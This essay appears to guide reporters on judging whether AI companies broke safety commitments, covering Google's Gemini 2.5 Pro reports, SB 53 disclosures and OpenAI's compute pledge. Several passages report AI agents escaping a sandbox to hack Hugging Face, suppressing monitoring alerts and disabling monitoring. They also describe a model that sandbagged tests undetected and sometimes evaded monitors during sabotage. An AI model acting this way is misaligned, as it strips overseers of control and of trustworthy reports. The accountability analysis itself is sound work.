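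In this first card, Google gave benchmark scores and the results of automated tests of how often the model violated its content policies. It said it had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results, promising a separate report soon. It also gave no results from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, and did not discuss bias or mention any outside testers. This was a partial report by the standard of the White House list. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, calling it "meager". Google told them that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

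Google published a fuller, 17-page document 34 days after the release, on April 28. In the version updated on May 9, also titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google disclosed that the March model had reached an internal warning threshold for assisting cyberattacks. That threshold is well below the level at which, under Google's safety framework, a model poses a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards, and Google concluded that the model had not reached that level. Providing such information is still part of the purpose of a safety report, and the public could use the model for weeks before reading it. The document mentions but does not name outside testers of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and Google wrote that it was reporting only its internal evaluations.

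On August 29, the activist group PauseAI UK released an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo safety checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". This did not answer the complaint, which was about timing, because the spokesperson did not say when the checks took place. Google then told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AISI only after the March 25 release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other testers.

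The table sets these facts against four readings of what Google had promised.

| Reading | What would break it | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report at release | No report on March 25 | First card on April 16 | Broken |
| Publish a report within a reasonable time | An unreasonable delay | First card after 22 days, fuller one after 34 | Arguable |
| Publish a report eventually | No report, and no realistic prospect of one | Two versions of the card by the end of April | Kept |
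| Name the outside testers of each model | No names by the time they were due | Unnamed testers mentioned in April, some named in August | Broken if names were due with the report |

On the second reading, the case against Google is fairly good but not conclusive. Doshi said on April 3 that the company had already run safety tests, so presumably it only had to write them up. OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models that same month and had published a safety report for them by the next day. AI models are also replaced quickly. Google's next version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was dated May 6, eight days after the fuller document appeared. On the other hand, 22 days is not very long, and nobody had defined "reasonable" beforehand.

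The number of days also depends on which document is counted. Google took 22 days if any model card counts as a report, and 34 if a report has to contain results on dangerous capabilities. In her story on the letter, Nolan mentions the short card and a longer report in late June, but not the April 28 document. Her readers could easily conclude that the details took three months to appear, while TIME's readers would learn that they took about five weeks.

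### The missing deadline

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who has tracked AI companies' safety practices, objected to the parliamentarians' letter in an online discussion. He pointed out that the Seoul clause on reporting capabilities does not require a company to report when it deploys a model, and that the White House commitment has the same gap. Google therefore hadn't necessarily broken either promise. He also thought public deployment was a poor moment to focus on, because most of the risk comes from companies' internal use of their models. In his view, other developers, particularly Meta and xAI, were far worse at publishing test results.

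The point about the deadline is correct and, unlike the remark about other developers, bears on whether Google broke its promise. On at least one reading that the words allow, Google kept its promise to report, so a flat statement that it broke the promise is not justified.

One participant replied that people naturally hear a promise to inform them as a promise to inform them in time. If a company says one thing, knows that its audience will infer another and later retreats to the literal words, the audience has a fair complaint. A company that wanted two months could have asked for them. This is a good argument for treating "at release" as the leading interpretation, and it weakens the case for "eventually", which would let a company postpone its report almost forever. But it does not settle whether the report is due on release day or within a reasonable time afterwards. Another comment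 favored a deadline of a month after release, arguing that an earlier one would lead companies to rush their tests and force safety staff to set the wrong priorities. By that standard, Google's first model card was on time and its fuller one was a few days late.

Other replies raised different clauses. They cited PauseAI's analysis, which accuses Google of explicitly violating paragraph VIII by not stating whether governments had taken part in testing, and TIME's finding that the UK AISI had received the model only after release. Stein-Perlman then apologized for criticizing the letter without reading everything and agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments. He added that perhaps he just didn't care much about these particular commitments. He did not withdraw his point about the deadline, and did not need to, because the replies supported a different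 charge.

### The clause on outside testers

Google's critics have their strongest case under Paragraph VIII. It requires a company to explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", so Google could have complied by stating that no government had tested the model. But Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked about the British and American institutes in April, and it gave a clear answer about the British one only in August. If the clause requires an explanation for each model, either at release or within a reasonable time, Google broke it. A five-month delay is hard to defend when the answer was short enough to put in an email.

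Even so, "explicitly violated" is a little too strong. The clause covers how a company assesses the risks of its "AI models and systems", in the plural, and doesn't explicitly require a new explanation with every release. Google could argue that a general account of its outside testing program was enough, and it had described such a program in an earlier technical report on Gemini 1.5. The clause also doesn't specify who should receive the explanation. Paragraph VII requires "public" transparency, but paragraph VIII only requires companies to "explain", under a heading about transparency to external actors, including governments. A company might therefore claim that a private explanation to officials is enough.

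I doubt many readers would find the last interpretation natural, and Google does not appear to have relied on it. The reading that a general account would suffice is more plausible, and it is enough to make a qualified statement safer. A reporter could write that Google appears to have broken its promise to explain the role of outside testers, and then quote the clause. It is even less certain that the explanation had to include testers' names, since a company can explain how outsiders take part without identifying them.

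The UK AISI's late access is a separate matter. In paragraph I, the companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Two sentences later, the paragraph adds that assessments should consider results from external evaluations "as appropriate". PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) combines phrases from these provisions into a commitment to conduct tests "before deploying" with input from "independent third-party evaluators", as appropriate. This wording suggests more strongly than the original that the outside input must come before release.

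The Seoul text does not entitle the UK AISI to early access. It mentions companies' "home governments", defined by where a company has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. The British institute could qualify as an independent evaluator or as a body that the American government considers appropriate, but "as appropriate" gives the company a lot of discretion. Late access is stronger evidence that Google DeepMind broke its June 2023 commitment to "early or priority access". A tester who receives a model after its public release has not had early access, although Google might argue that the institute had priority in some other way.

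Google would have broken Paragraph I on any reading if it had not assessed the model's risks at all before deploying it. Some critics inferred from the late report that the testing was unfinished. Bankston raised this possibility, but he also suggested that Google might have finished the tests and adopted a policy of withholding the results until a wider release. Google wrote in the April card that it had done evaluations and red teaming "prior to release", but those words are missing from the matching sentence in the May version. The change may be only an edit, but a reporter should ask about it.

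### Whether an "experimental" release counts

Doshi defended the missing card by calling the release experimental. She said such releases let the company collect feedback from a limited rollout and improve the model before its production launch. Distinguishing experimental from production releases is sensible, because few people would say a company had deployed an unfinished model to the public by giving it to a few hundred testers, and a detailed report on a version that will change next week may not be very useful.

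But Gemini 2.5 Pro was not limited in that way. Days before Doshi gave her explanation, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, writing that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". The parliamentarians argue in their letter that when anyone on the internet can use a frontier system, its developer has deployed it "in every meaningful sense". That seems right, because if the label alone decided the matter, a company could avoid the duty indefinitely by calling every release experimental.

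Google's own documents also make the label look unimportant. The April card describes a "Preview" model, but its benchmark results come from the experimental version of March 25. In a footnote to the May card, Google explained that it was renaming the Preview model the Experimental version. The model apparently did not change between March 25 and April 16.

The dispute over the word "deployment" matters less than it seems, because not every clause uses the word. Paragraph I does, but the White House commitment covers "public releases", and a model that anyone can use is a public release even if it is also an experiment. The Seoul clause on reporting capabilities mentions neither deployment nor release. Google's defense is therefore strongest against paragraph I, where Google needs it least because the company says it had already tested the model.

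For the White House commitment to apply, the release must also be "significant" and the model more powerful overall than any already available. Gemini 2.5 Pro led on many tests and entered a widely used public ranking of chatbots in first place. It trailed on some tests, but the word "overall" allows for a few losses. In Google's first card, for example, it scored 63.8% on a test of software engineering, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3%.

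### Whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model

OpenAI used a different argument about scope in April 2025. It released GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a system card, and a spokesperson told the technology news site TechCrunch that there would be none because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". Google was asking for more time, but if OpenAI's argument holds, OpenAI never owed a report under these commitments.

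The argument does hold under the White House definition, which covers only models more powerful overall than any already released. GPT-4.1 was not. In Google's May card, which uses developers' own figures and public leaderboards, GPT-4.1 scores lower than the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on all six tests compared. GPT-4.1 scored 66.3% on a set of difficult science questions, against 84.0% for Gemini, and 54.6% on the software engineering test, against 63.8%.

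The Seoul definition is slightly broader, because it includes models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The Seoul commitments would therefore cover a model that only matched the leading one, while the White House commitments would not. GPT-4.1 did not match the leading model, so the difference doesn't help OpenAI's critics.

OpenAI chose a weaker comparison than it needed. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, wrote in May that GPT-4.1 "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* (2025). But OpenAI released o3 on April 16, two days after GPT-4.1, so o3 was not among the "currently released models" when the duty would have arisen. A reporter who checked only Heidecke's example might think the defense had failed, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had been available for almost three weeks when GPT-4.1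 came out, which is enough to support the defense.

Critics had good reasons to think OpenAI should have published a report anyway, but those reasons are not evidence that it had promised one. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said GPT-4.1's improved performance made a report all the more important. Kahn and Nolan noted that OpenAI advertised the model as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks below the company's threshold for withholding a release. Without new results, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold.

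Other statements by OpenAI come closer to a general promise. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) notes that, before the Bletchley summit, the company called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability. This describes the importance of the cards but does not commit OpenAI to publishing one for every model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who has criticized the company, told TechCrunch that each company decides "whether or when" to release a card for a given model. A headline could fairly report that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, but not that it broke a promise.

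Because the White House commitments define the models they cover relative to the industry's leading model, a company can release a powerful model that millions of people use and owe no report if a competitor has already released a better one. The same model might have required a report if it had come out a month earlier. This odd result is worth reporting in itself. It also means that reporters have to compare a model with what was available on its release date, not when they write the story.

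### Why reporters should quote and link the text

Paraphrases drop most of these distinctions. Both TIME and Nolan wrote that the Seoul signatories had promised to "publicly report" capabilities and risk assessments. The original text uses those words for capabilities, limitations and uses, while paragraph VII, which has exceptions, covers transparency about risk assessments. Merging the two makes the promise look stricter than it was. Neither mentioned that the text had no deadline, although the accusation was mainly about a delay.

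Nolan's August story dates the Seoul summit to February 2024 instead of May. The error doesn't affect the argument about Gemini, but Fortune had given the right month in April 2025, and a reader who notices the mistake has reason to wonder whether the reporter consulted the document. The UK government's official page shows the document's publication date. It also shows that the government added more signatories in February 2025, so a reporter writing about one of those companies would need to check when it joined.

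Quoting the disputed clause and linking to the whole document lets readers check the date, definitions and exceptions, and decide which reading is best. It also protects the reporter: if Fortune had printed the Seoul clause beside its charge, Stein-Perlman's objection would have been visible from the start, and the magazine could have answered it or softened the claim before publication.

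## Proving that something did not happen

After deciding how to interpret a promise, a reporter still has to show that the company failed to keep it. Anyone could check whether Google's model card was missing, but many promises concern tests, reviews and budgets that outsiders cannot see. Finding no sign of them is some evidence that the company broke its promise, but its strength depends on how likely the reporter would have been to find signs if the company had kept it.

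Failing to find something is good evidence that it did not happen only if the search would probably have found it had it happened. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much difference this makes. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the company did not act, and let d be the probability that the search would find a trace if the company did act. If the search never turns up a trace of something that did not happen, then

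P(did not act | found nothing) = p / (p + (1 − p) × (1 − d))

Suppose the reporter starts from even odds. A careful search might find a published document 98% of the time, so finding none raises the probability that the document does not exist to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02), or about 0.98. An internal act, such as a meeting to review a model's risks, might leave a public trace only 30% of the time. Finding no trace raises the probability that the meeting never took place to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.59, so the reporter should still be nearly undecided.

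The reporter's initial confidence matters too. If a good search fails to find a document, a reporter who began 80% confident that the company did act should still be about 93% sure that the document does not exist. For the internal meeting, the same reporter should be only 26% sure that it never happened.

More searching helps only if it could catch what the earlier search missed. Suppose a meeting might leave three traces, each with a 30% chance of being found. If those chances are independent, finding none of the traces raises the probability that the meeting didn't happen from 0.5 to about 0.74. But if the company keeps everything about its reviews confidential, all three traces will be missing for the same reason, and the probability stays near 0.59, the same as after checking for only one. A reporter in that position would do better to find one person who would certainly know whether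 the meeting happened.

When a commitment forbids an act, a reporter can prove a breach by showing that the act took place, without having to prove an absence. According to modelrepublic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, so the dispute was about the commitment's scope.

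### Who would know

The table sorts four common absences by the people who could confirm them.

| What did not happen | Who would know | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The company published no document | Anyone who looks | Archived copies of the pages where the company would have put it |
| The company gave an outside tester no access | The tester | The tester's dated access records, or its statement that it had none |
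| The company skipped an internal review | The people who run the review | The dated sign-off, or a reviewer's statement that there was none |
| The company did not supply promised resources | People who see the totals for the whole company | Allocation records for the whole period |

A reporter who says a document is missing needs archived copies of the company's site, because the company may add the document later. The reporter also has to look for the content under other names. California's SB 53, for example, lets a developer put its required disclosures in a system card, so the absence of a page titled "transparency report" doesn't show that the disclosures are missing.

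Even if the UK AISI states that it did not receive a model before release, other testers may have received it. To show that no outsider tested the model, a reporter has to ask every plausible tester or get the company to admit it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes this easier. It requires large developers to publish a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" before or when they deploy a new frontier model. Anyone can check whether the summary was published, but a missing summary does not prove that there were no testers.

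To show that a review was skipped, a reporter needs a source whose job would have included it, such as a member of the committee that should have held it. An engineer on another team who never heard of a review is a much weaker witness. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the gravest risks when they report a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they report it to a journalist. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but reporters cannot request these summaries because they are exempt from California's public records law.

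Even the people running a lab sometimes do not know what its AI agents have done. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes OpenAI's claim that it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, adds that the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in October that it had found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do this, an empty alert log is weak evidence of good behavior, even for the staff who run the monitoring.

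It is even harder to prove that a company did not provide promised resources, because most insiders know about only part of the allocation. A team's head may know that the company refused the team's requests for computing power, as in the dispute over OpenAI's 20% promise, but not know what other teams received for the same purpose.

### The risk tiers OpenAI did not publish

The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI, which Forlini reported on September 14, 2026, begins with an omission that anyone can check. In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 requires of large developers, with numbered tiers for describing how dangerous a model is. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini writes that the system cards for all three releases contain no tiers, and the Midas Project concluded that OpenAI had broken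 the law at least three times.

The tiers are almost certainly missing. A system card is the obvious place for them, and OpenAI did not point Fortune to any when it replied. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists six amendments up to September 29, four of them after the story appeared. OpenAI even recorded a correction to its scores on a health benchmark, but no entry mentions risk tiers.

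It is much less certain that OpenAI had promised to publish them. Forlini describes OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* as committing the company to assess each new model in four categories of risk and assign it a tier from one to three in each, but the framework's wording is looser. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that before accepting the risk that remains after safeguards, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". It defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, the fourth category, and calls its approach to that category "exploratory".

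OpenAI also says it will document its assessment results in a report and publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere at launch, but it does not expressly promise to publish the tiers. A reporter therefore has to distinguish three possible failures, which need different evidence.

| Possible failure | Would it break the framework? | Would it break SB 53? | Who could show it |
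|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published no tier | Not expressly | Not expressly | Anyone |
| OpenAI assessed a risk but published no summary or result | Yes, if it gave no details elsewhere | Yes | A reader of the system card, with an insider to confirm the assessment |
| OpenAI did not assess the risk | Yes, except perhaps for manipulation | Yes, because the company must comply with its framework | The staff who carry out or review assessments |

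The missing tiers are only modest evidence that OpenAI did not assign any. If OpenAI would have published assigned tiers half the time, their absence raises the probability that it assigned none from 50% to about 67%. Their absence from all three system cards adds little, because a single decision not to publish tiers would explain all three.

A reporter can sometimes prove a breach without knowing what happened inside the company. Suppose an OpenAI system card really contained nothing about loss of control. Either OpenAI had assessed the risk and withheld the summary, which would break SB 53's duty to publish, or it had not assessed the risk, which would break the duty to follow its own framework. The reporter could say that OpenAI had failed in one duty or the other.

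OpenAI might answer that it had redacted the summary, since the Act allows redactions to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. But a developer that redacts must describe what it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years, so an unexplained gap is hard to defend as a redaction. If the Attorney General obtained the retained text, it would also show whether OpenAI had removed anything.

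The argument fails if OpenAI published the substance of its assessment under another heading, as it clearly did for cyberattacks. Forlini writes that no section of the system cards corresponds to any of the framework's four categories, but the Astra card opens with the model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the highest level in its older Preparedness Framework, because with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. That closely matches the new framework's description of Tier 3 for cyberattacks, so a reader can work out the tier and the missing label makes little practical difference.

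Loss of control is a harder case for OpenAI because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk. The Astra card still contains much relevant evidence. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor. OpenAI also found that, when told to try to escape monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes evade its internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

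A model reaches the framework's Tier 2 for loss of control if it roughly matches an expert human on long, complex tasks and can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of tests. Astra meets the second condition only if "sometimes" in a few adversarial tests counts as "reliably" across many. Outsiders cannot easily judge that, and they would know how OpenAI judged it if the company had reported the tier. OpenAI could argue that it published the results of its assessment as the Act requires. The Midas Project could answer that the assessment is meant to decide whether the overall risk is acceptable, so individual test scores are not its result.

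The fair conclusion is that OpenAI published no risk tiers for these releases, that nobody has shown whether it assigned them internally, and that it may have broken SB 53. Forlini's headline claims no more than this, but the body of the story says the allegations concern OpenAI's "failure to publish a required risk assessment", which equates the missing tier with a missing assessment and takes for granted that the law required it.

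The count of three violations also needs care, because one good defense could apply to all three. Under SB 53, a company does not "deploy" a model by giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it, so whether the preview counts as a deployment depends on who received it and why.

### OpenAI's reply and what followed

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, while the new framework explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". This describes how the two documents fit together, but it doesn't establish whether anyone at OpenAI assigned Astra a tier for loss of control before the release on September 3.

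When OpenAI announced the new framework, it similarly described it as a public document focused on specific legal obligations. But OpenAI states in the framework that this is its "Frontier AI Framework" under the California law, so it is the document the company has to comply with, even if the Preparedness Framework guides more of its daily work.

OpenAI's use of the word "confident" is some evidence that it complied, because SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The evidence is weak, however, because the Act excuses statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, and OpenAI may sincerely hold a lenient view of what its framework requires. A reporter would learn more by asking which tier OpenAI assigned to Astra for loss of control, when it did so, and who reviewed the decision.

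OpenAI had been more specific in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused it of violating SB 53 with another model, GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said its framework required extra safeguards for a model with high cyber risk only when that risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. The company said the watchdog had misread the framework but acknowledged that its wording was "ambiguous". That dispute was mainly about whether the safeguards were required, whereas in September outsiders still did not know whether OpenAI had done the thing in question.

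California's November 16 suit against OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face attack and the company's assurances about its safeguards, so it does not confirm the Midas Project's charge. The statutes listed on its cover page are those on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about how safely it tested its models. According to Boone, an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

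The complaint also shows how much can happen inside a company without becoming public. Bonta writes that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A reporter counting only the incidents in the news would have found far fewer.

Even a state with the power to demand documents can struggle to get them. Bonta writes that OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government the power to verify them. If Bonta's account is right, verification is proving difficult, but his failure to obtain a record would not show that none exists.

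### What a score of zero means

Researchers who compare many companies face the same problem on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on public evidence that they had kept the White House commitments. The average score was 54%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%. Companies could earn one point on this commitment for each of three measures: cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could reach the weights. The sixteen companies could therefore earn 48 points in total, and 17% of that is about eight points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of these between them.

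A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate documents, so it matters where they looked. They used what the companies had published by the end of 2024 and deliberately excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. This was fair to the companies, since each could raise its score by publishing more. The researchers also acknowledge that they may have missed some documents, partly because companies take pages down or bury them in their websites.

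Suppose that 80 of every 100 companies limit access to their weights, and that a quarter of those 80 publish enough to earn the point. The other 60 score zero, and so do the 20 companies that do not limit access. Only 20 of the 80 companies with a zero have therefore failed to do what they promised. A zero raises the probability that a company failed from 20% to 25%, which is far too low to support reporting that it did.

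Public reporting is the exception because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it was the only one of the eight commitments in which the companies promised to publish information about their conduct. A company that has published no safety evaluations has not reported them, even if it ran some privately. A score of zero for publishing evaluations is therefore good evidence that the company did not do what it promised, provided that the search was thorough and the company had released a model that the commitment covered.

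A full score also has limits, because it is based on the company's own description of what it does. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI wrote that it runs its models in sandboxes, or isolated environments, "with restricted egress by default", meaning it limits their outside connections. A researcher could reasonably have given it credit for that in June, but in July its agents broke out and reached the internet. The description may have been accurate, but it did not show that the safeguard would work.

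The 54% means that researchers found public evidence for about half of what the companies had promised. A headline saying that AI companies keep only half their promises would misreport it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal work could answer some questions that public documents leave open. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for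 delays.

An evaluator in this position is a much better witness than a reporter searching online. If a safety review is as likely as not to have happened, and the evaluator would notice one 90% of the time, then seeing no review raises the probability that none happened from 0.5 to about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for the outsider in the earlier example. This holds only if the evaluator was present at the relevant time and had access to the relevant team. An evaluator whose agreement covers only the monitoring of agents may not know whether the company reviewed a model's biological risks.

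Redactions should weaken findings of absence less than other findings. The sentence "the company did not review this risk before release" reveals no trade secret and would not help an attacker, so a narrow right to redact should not cover it. OpenAI's right to redact "confidential" information may be broader, because a company could treat the existence of an internal review as confidential. If OpenAI removed the name of the model and the nature of the risk, the evaluator could still report that the company had skipped a required step, but a reporter could not match that finding to a particular promise.

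An evaluator's report that does not mention a review is harder to interpret. The review may have gone ahead without problems, fallen outside the evaluator's scope, or appeared in a passage that the company removed. SB 53 requires developers to describe the redactions in documents they publish to comply with the Act, but this requirement does not cover an evaluator's own report. A reporter should ask the evaluator whether it examined the subject and whether the company cut anything about it. The evaluator may be able to answer both questions without revealing what it saw. If the company has asked for a delay, the reporter also needs to know when the report will appear, because until then the lack of a published finding is not evidence that the review took place.

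## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute

Nobody disputes that OpenAI made its most famous safety promise. The company published it on July 5 in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), under the names of Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The post announced a Superalignment team that was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI pledged to give this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where "compute" means computing power.

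The rest of the case is much harder, because the announcement set no schedule and outsiders cannot see how OpenAI divides its chips.

### Twenty percent of what, and for whom

The words "to date" limit the promise to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Later that month, Filan asked Leike about the figure in *24* (Filan, 2023), an episode of his podcast. Leike said it covered everything OpenAI had access to at the time plus everything it had ordered, and he gave Wiblin, another podcast host, the same definition. His answers are good evidence of what the promise meant, because he had co-written it and nobody was yet accusing OpenAI of breaking it.

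Compute that OpenAI ordered later therefore doesn't count. Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep the proportion at 20 percent as it acquired more compute, and Leike said that depended on how things went. Wiblin repeated a point others had made, that a fifth of the 2023 amount could become a small share of a growing total. Leike replied that the right comparison was with what OpenAI had previously invested in alignment, and that the increase was a lot more than threefold.

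Many people thought OpenAI had promised more than it had. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which could easily mean all the compute it would acquire in that time. Even Wiblin introduced his interview by saying that OpenAI was committing 20% of its computational resources. Anyone who holds OpenAI to a fifth of its current compute will be too quick to find a breach.

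OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", not to the Superalignment team specifically, and expected "many teams to contribute". Leike told Wiblin that another team might scale up a method his researchers had developed and use much of the compute doing so. So when Kahn wrote in Fortune that OpenAI had failed to give the team a promised fifth of its computing power, he was describing a slightly different commitment.

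For the first year, this difference probably matters little. Leike told Filan that Superalignment had taken over OpenAI's research on alignment problems that did not exist yet, while other teams worked on aligning its current products. If one of those teams had been using ten times as much compute as Superalignment on superintelligence, Leike, as head of alignment, would almost certainly have known.

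### What insiders reported

Kahn's story appeared on May 21, 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Half a dozen anonymous sources told him that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI models. The team had a regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. The sources said that managers routinely turned down the flex requests, even though the team never came close to using 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. By their account, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither answered Kahn, and OpenAI did not comment.

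Leike had supported part of this under his own name, posting after he resigned that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. But he gave no percentage, and a team with ambitious plans could struggle for compute even if it received everything its employer had promised.

The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and lost his influence once Altman returned. One said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts include a shortage, so the disagreement barely weakens that claim. It matters more for judging OpenAI's intentions. A shortage from the first month suggests that the company never planned to supply much compute early on, while a later one suggests that it changed its mind.

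In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a more exact figure in the New Yorker. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its resources at between one and two percent of the company's compute, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, a commentary that quotes the passage at length. A researcher on the team added that most of this compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was reserving better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this account of where the better chips went, but its denial does not address the size of the team's share.

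Tech Brew summarized the finding as a share of around 1%–2% "on the oldest hardware", which implies that all of the team's compute was on the oldest hardware, when the finding was that most of it was. The summary also leaves out OpenAI's denial. A reporter who found the figure in both publications would still have only the New Yorker's four sources for it.

### What one to two percent means on each schedule

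One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever given the team a clear metric for the 20%. The promise might have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

To compare these versions, suppose that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units a year, or 400 over the four years. On the simplest reading of the promise, OpenAI would set aside a fifth of its chips, or 20 units a year and 80 in total. Supplying 5 units a year would total 20, which is a fifth of one year's supply but 5% of the supply for the whole period. A schedule that supplies most of the compute near the end could reach either total. The table shows how a team that received 1 or 2 units in the first year would stand under each version.

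| Schedule | Units in each year | Total | After a first year of 1 or 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the supply every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | Short by 18 or 19 units |
| A fifth of one year's supply, spread evenly | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | Short by 3 or 4 units |
| A fifth of one year's supply, mostly at the end | 2, 2, 2, 14 | 20 | On schedule, or 1 unit short |
| A fifth of the four-year supply, mostly at the end | 2, 2, 2, 74 | 80 | On schedule, or 1 unit short |

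A team with one or two percent was therefore far behind on both even schedules. It would also have been behind if OpenAI had meant to build up gradually, for instance from 5 units to 10, 15 and then 20. But the same share is about what one would expect if most of the compute was to come at the end. (If that schedule starts at 1 unit a year instead of 2, even the lower figure is on time.)

The first year still had about six weeks left when Kahn's story appeared. To reach even 5 units by July 5, OpenAI would have had to increase the supply more than tenfold for those weeks. Nobody has suggested that it did, and it had just disbanded the team.

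The 74 units in the last row are about three-quarters of a year's supply from the original chips, but OpenAI could have used newer chips instead. If its total had grown to 1,000 units a year by then, 74 units would be only 7.4% of it. When a company's compute is growing quickly, a fixed promise becomes easier to keep the longer the company waits.

### A percentage of a later total

These results assume that the one to two percent is a share of the compute secured by July 2023. The New Yorker's sources spoke of "the company's compute", which may mean all the compute OpenAI was running when they worked there. If that total was larger than 100 units, the team received more than 1 or 2 units.

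Suppose OpenAI was running 300 units a year by early 2024. One to two percent of that is 3 to 6 units, so at the upper end the team would have received the 5 units the second schedule requires. But for the team to receive 20 units, OpenAI would have needed a total of 1,000 units if the team's share was two percent, or 2,000 if it was one percent. The company's compute would have had to grow ten- or twentyfold within a year of the promise.

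Growth that large is very unlikely, particularly because the base of 100 units already included everything on order. Many of the chips that arrived in those months must have been part of that base. The correction could even lower the estimate. If deliveries were slow and only 60 units were running, one to two percent would be 0.6 to 1.2 units.

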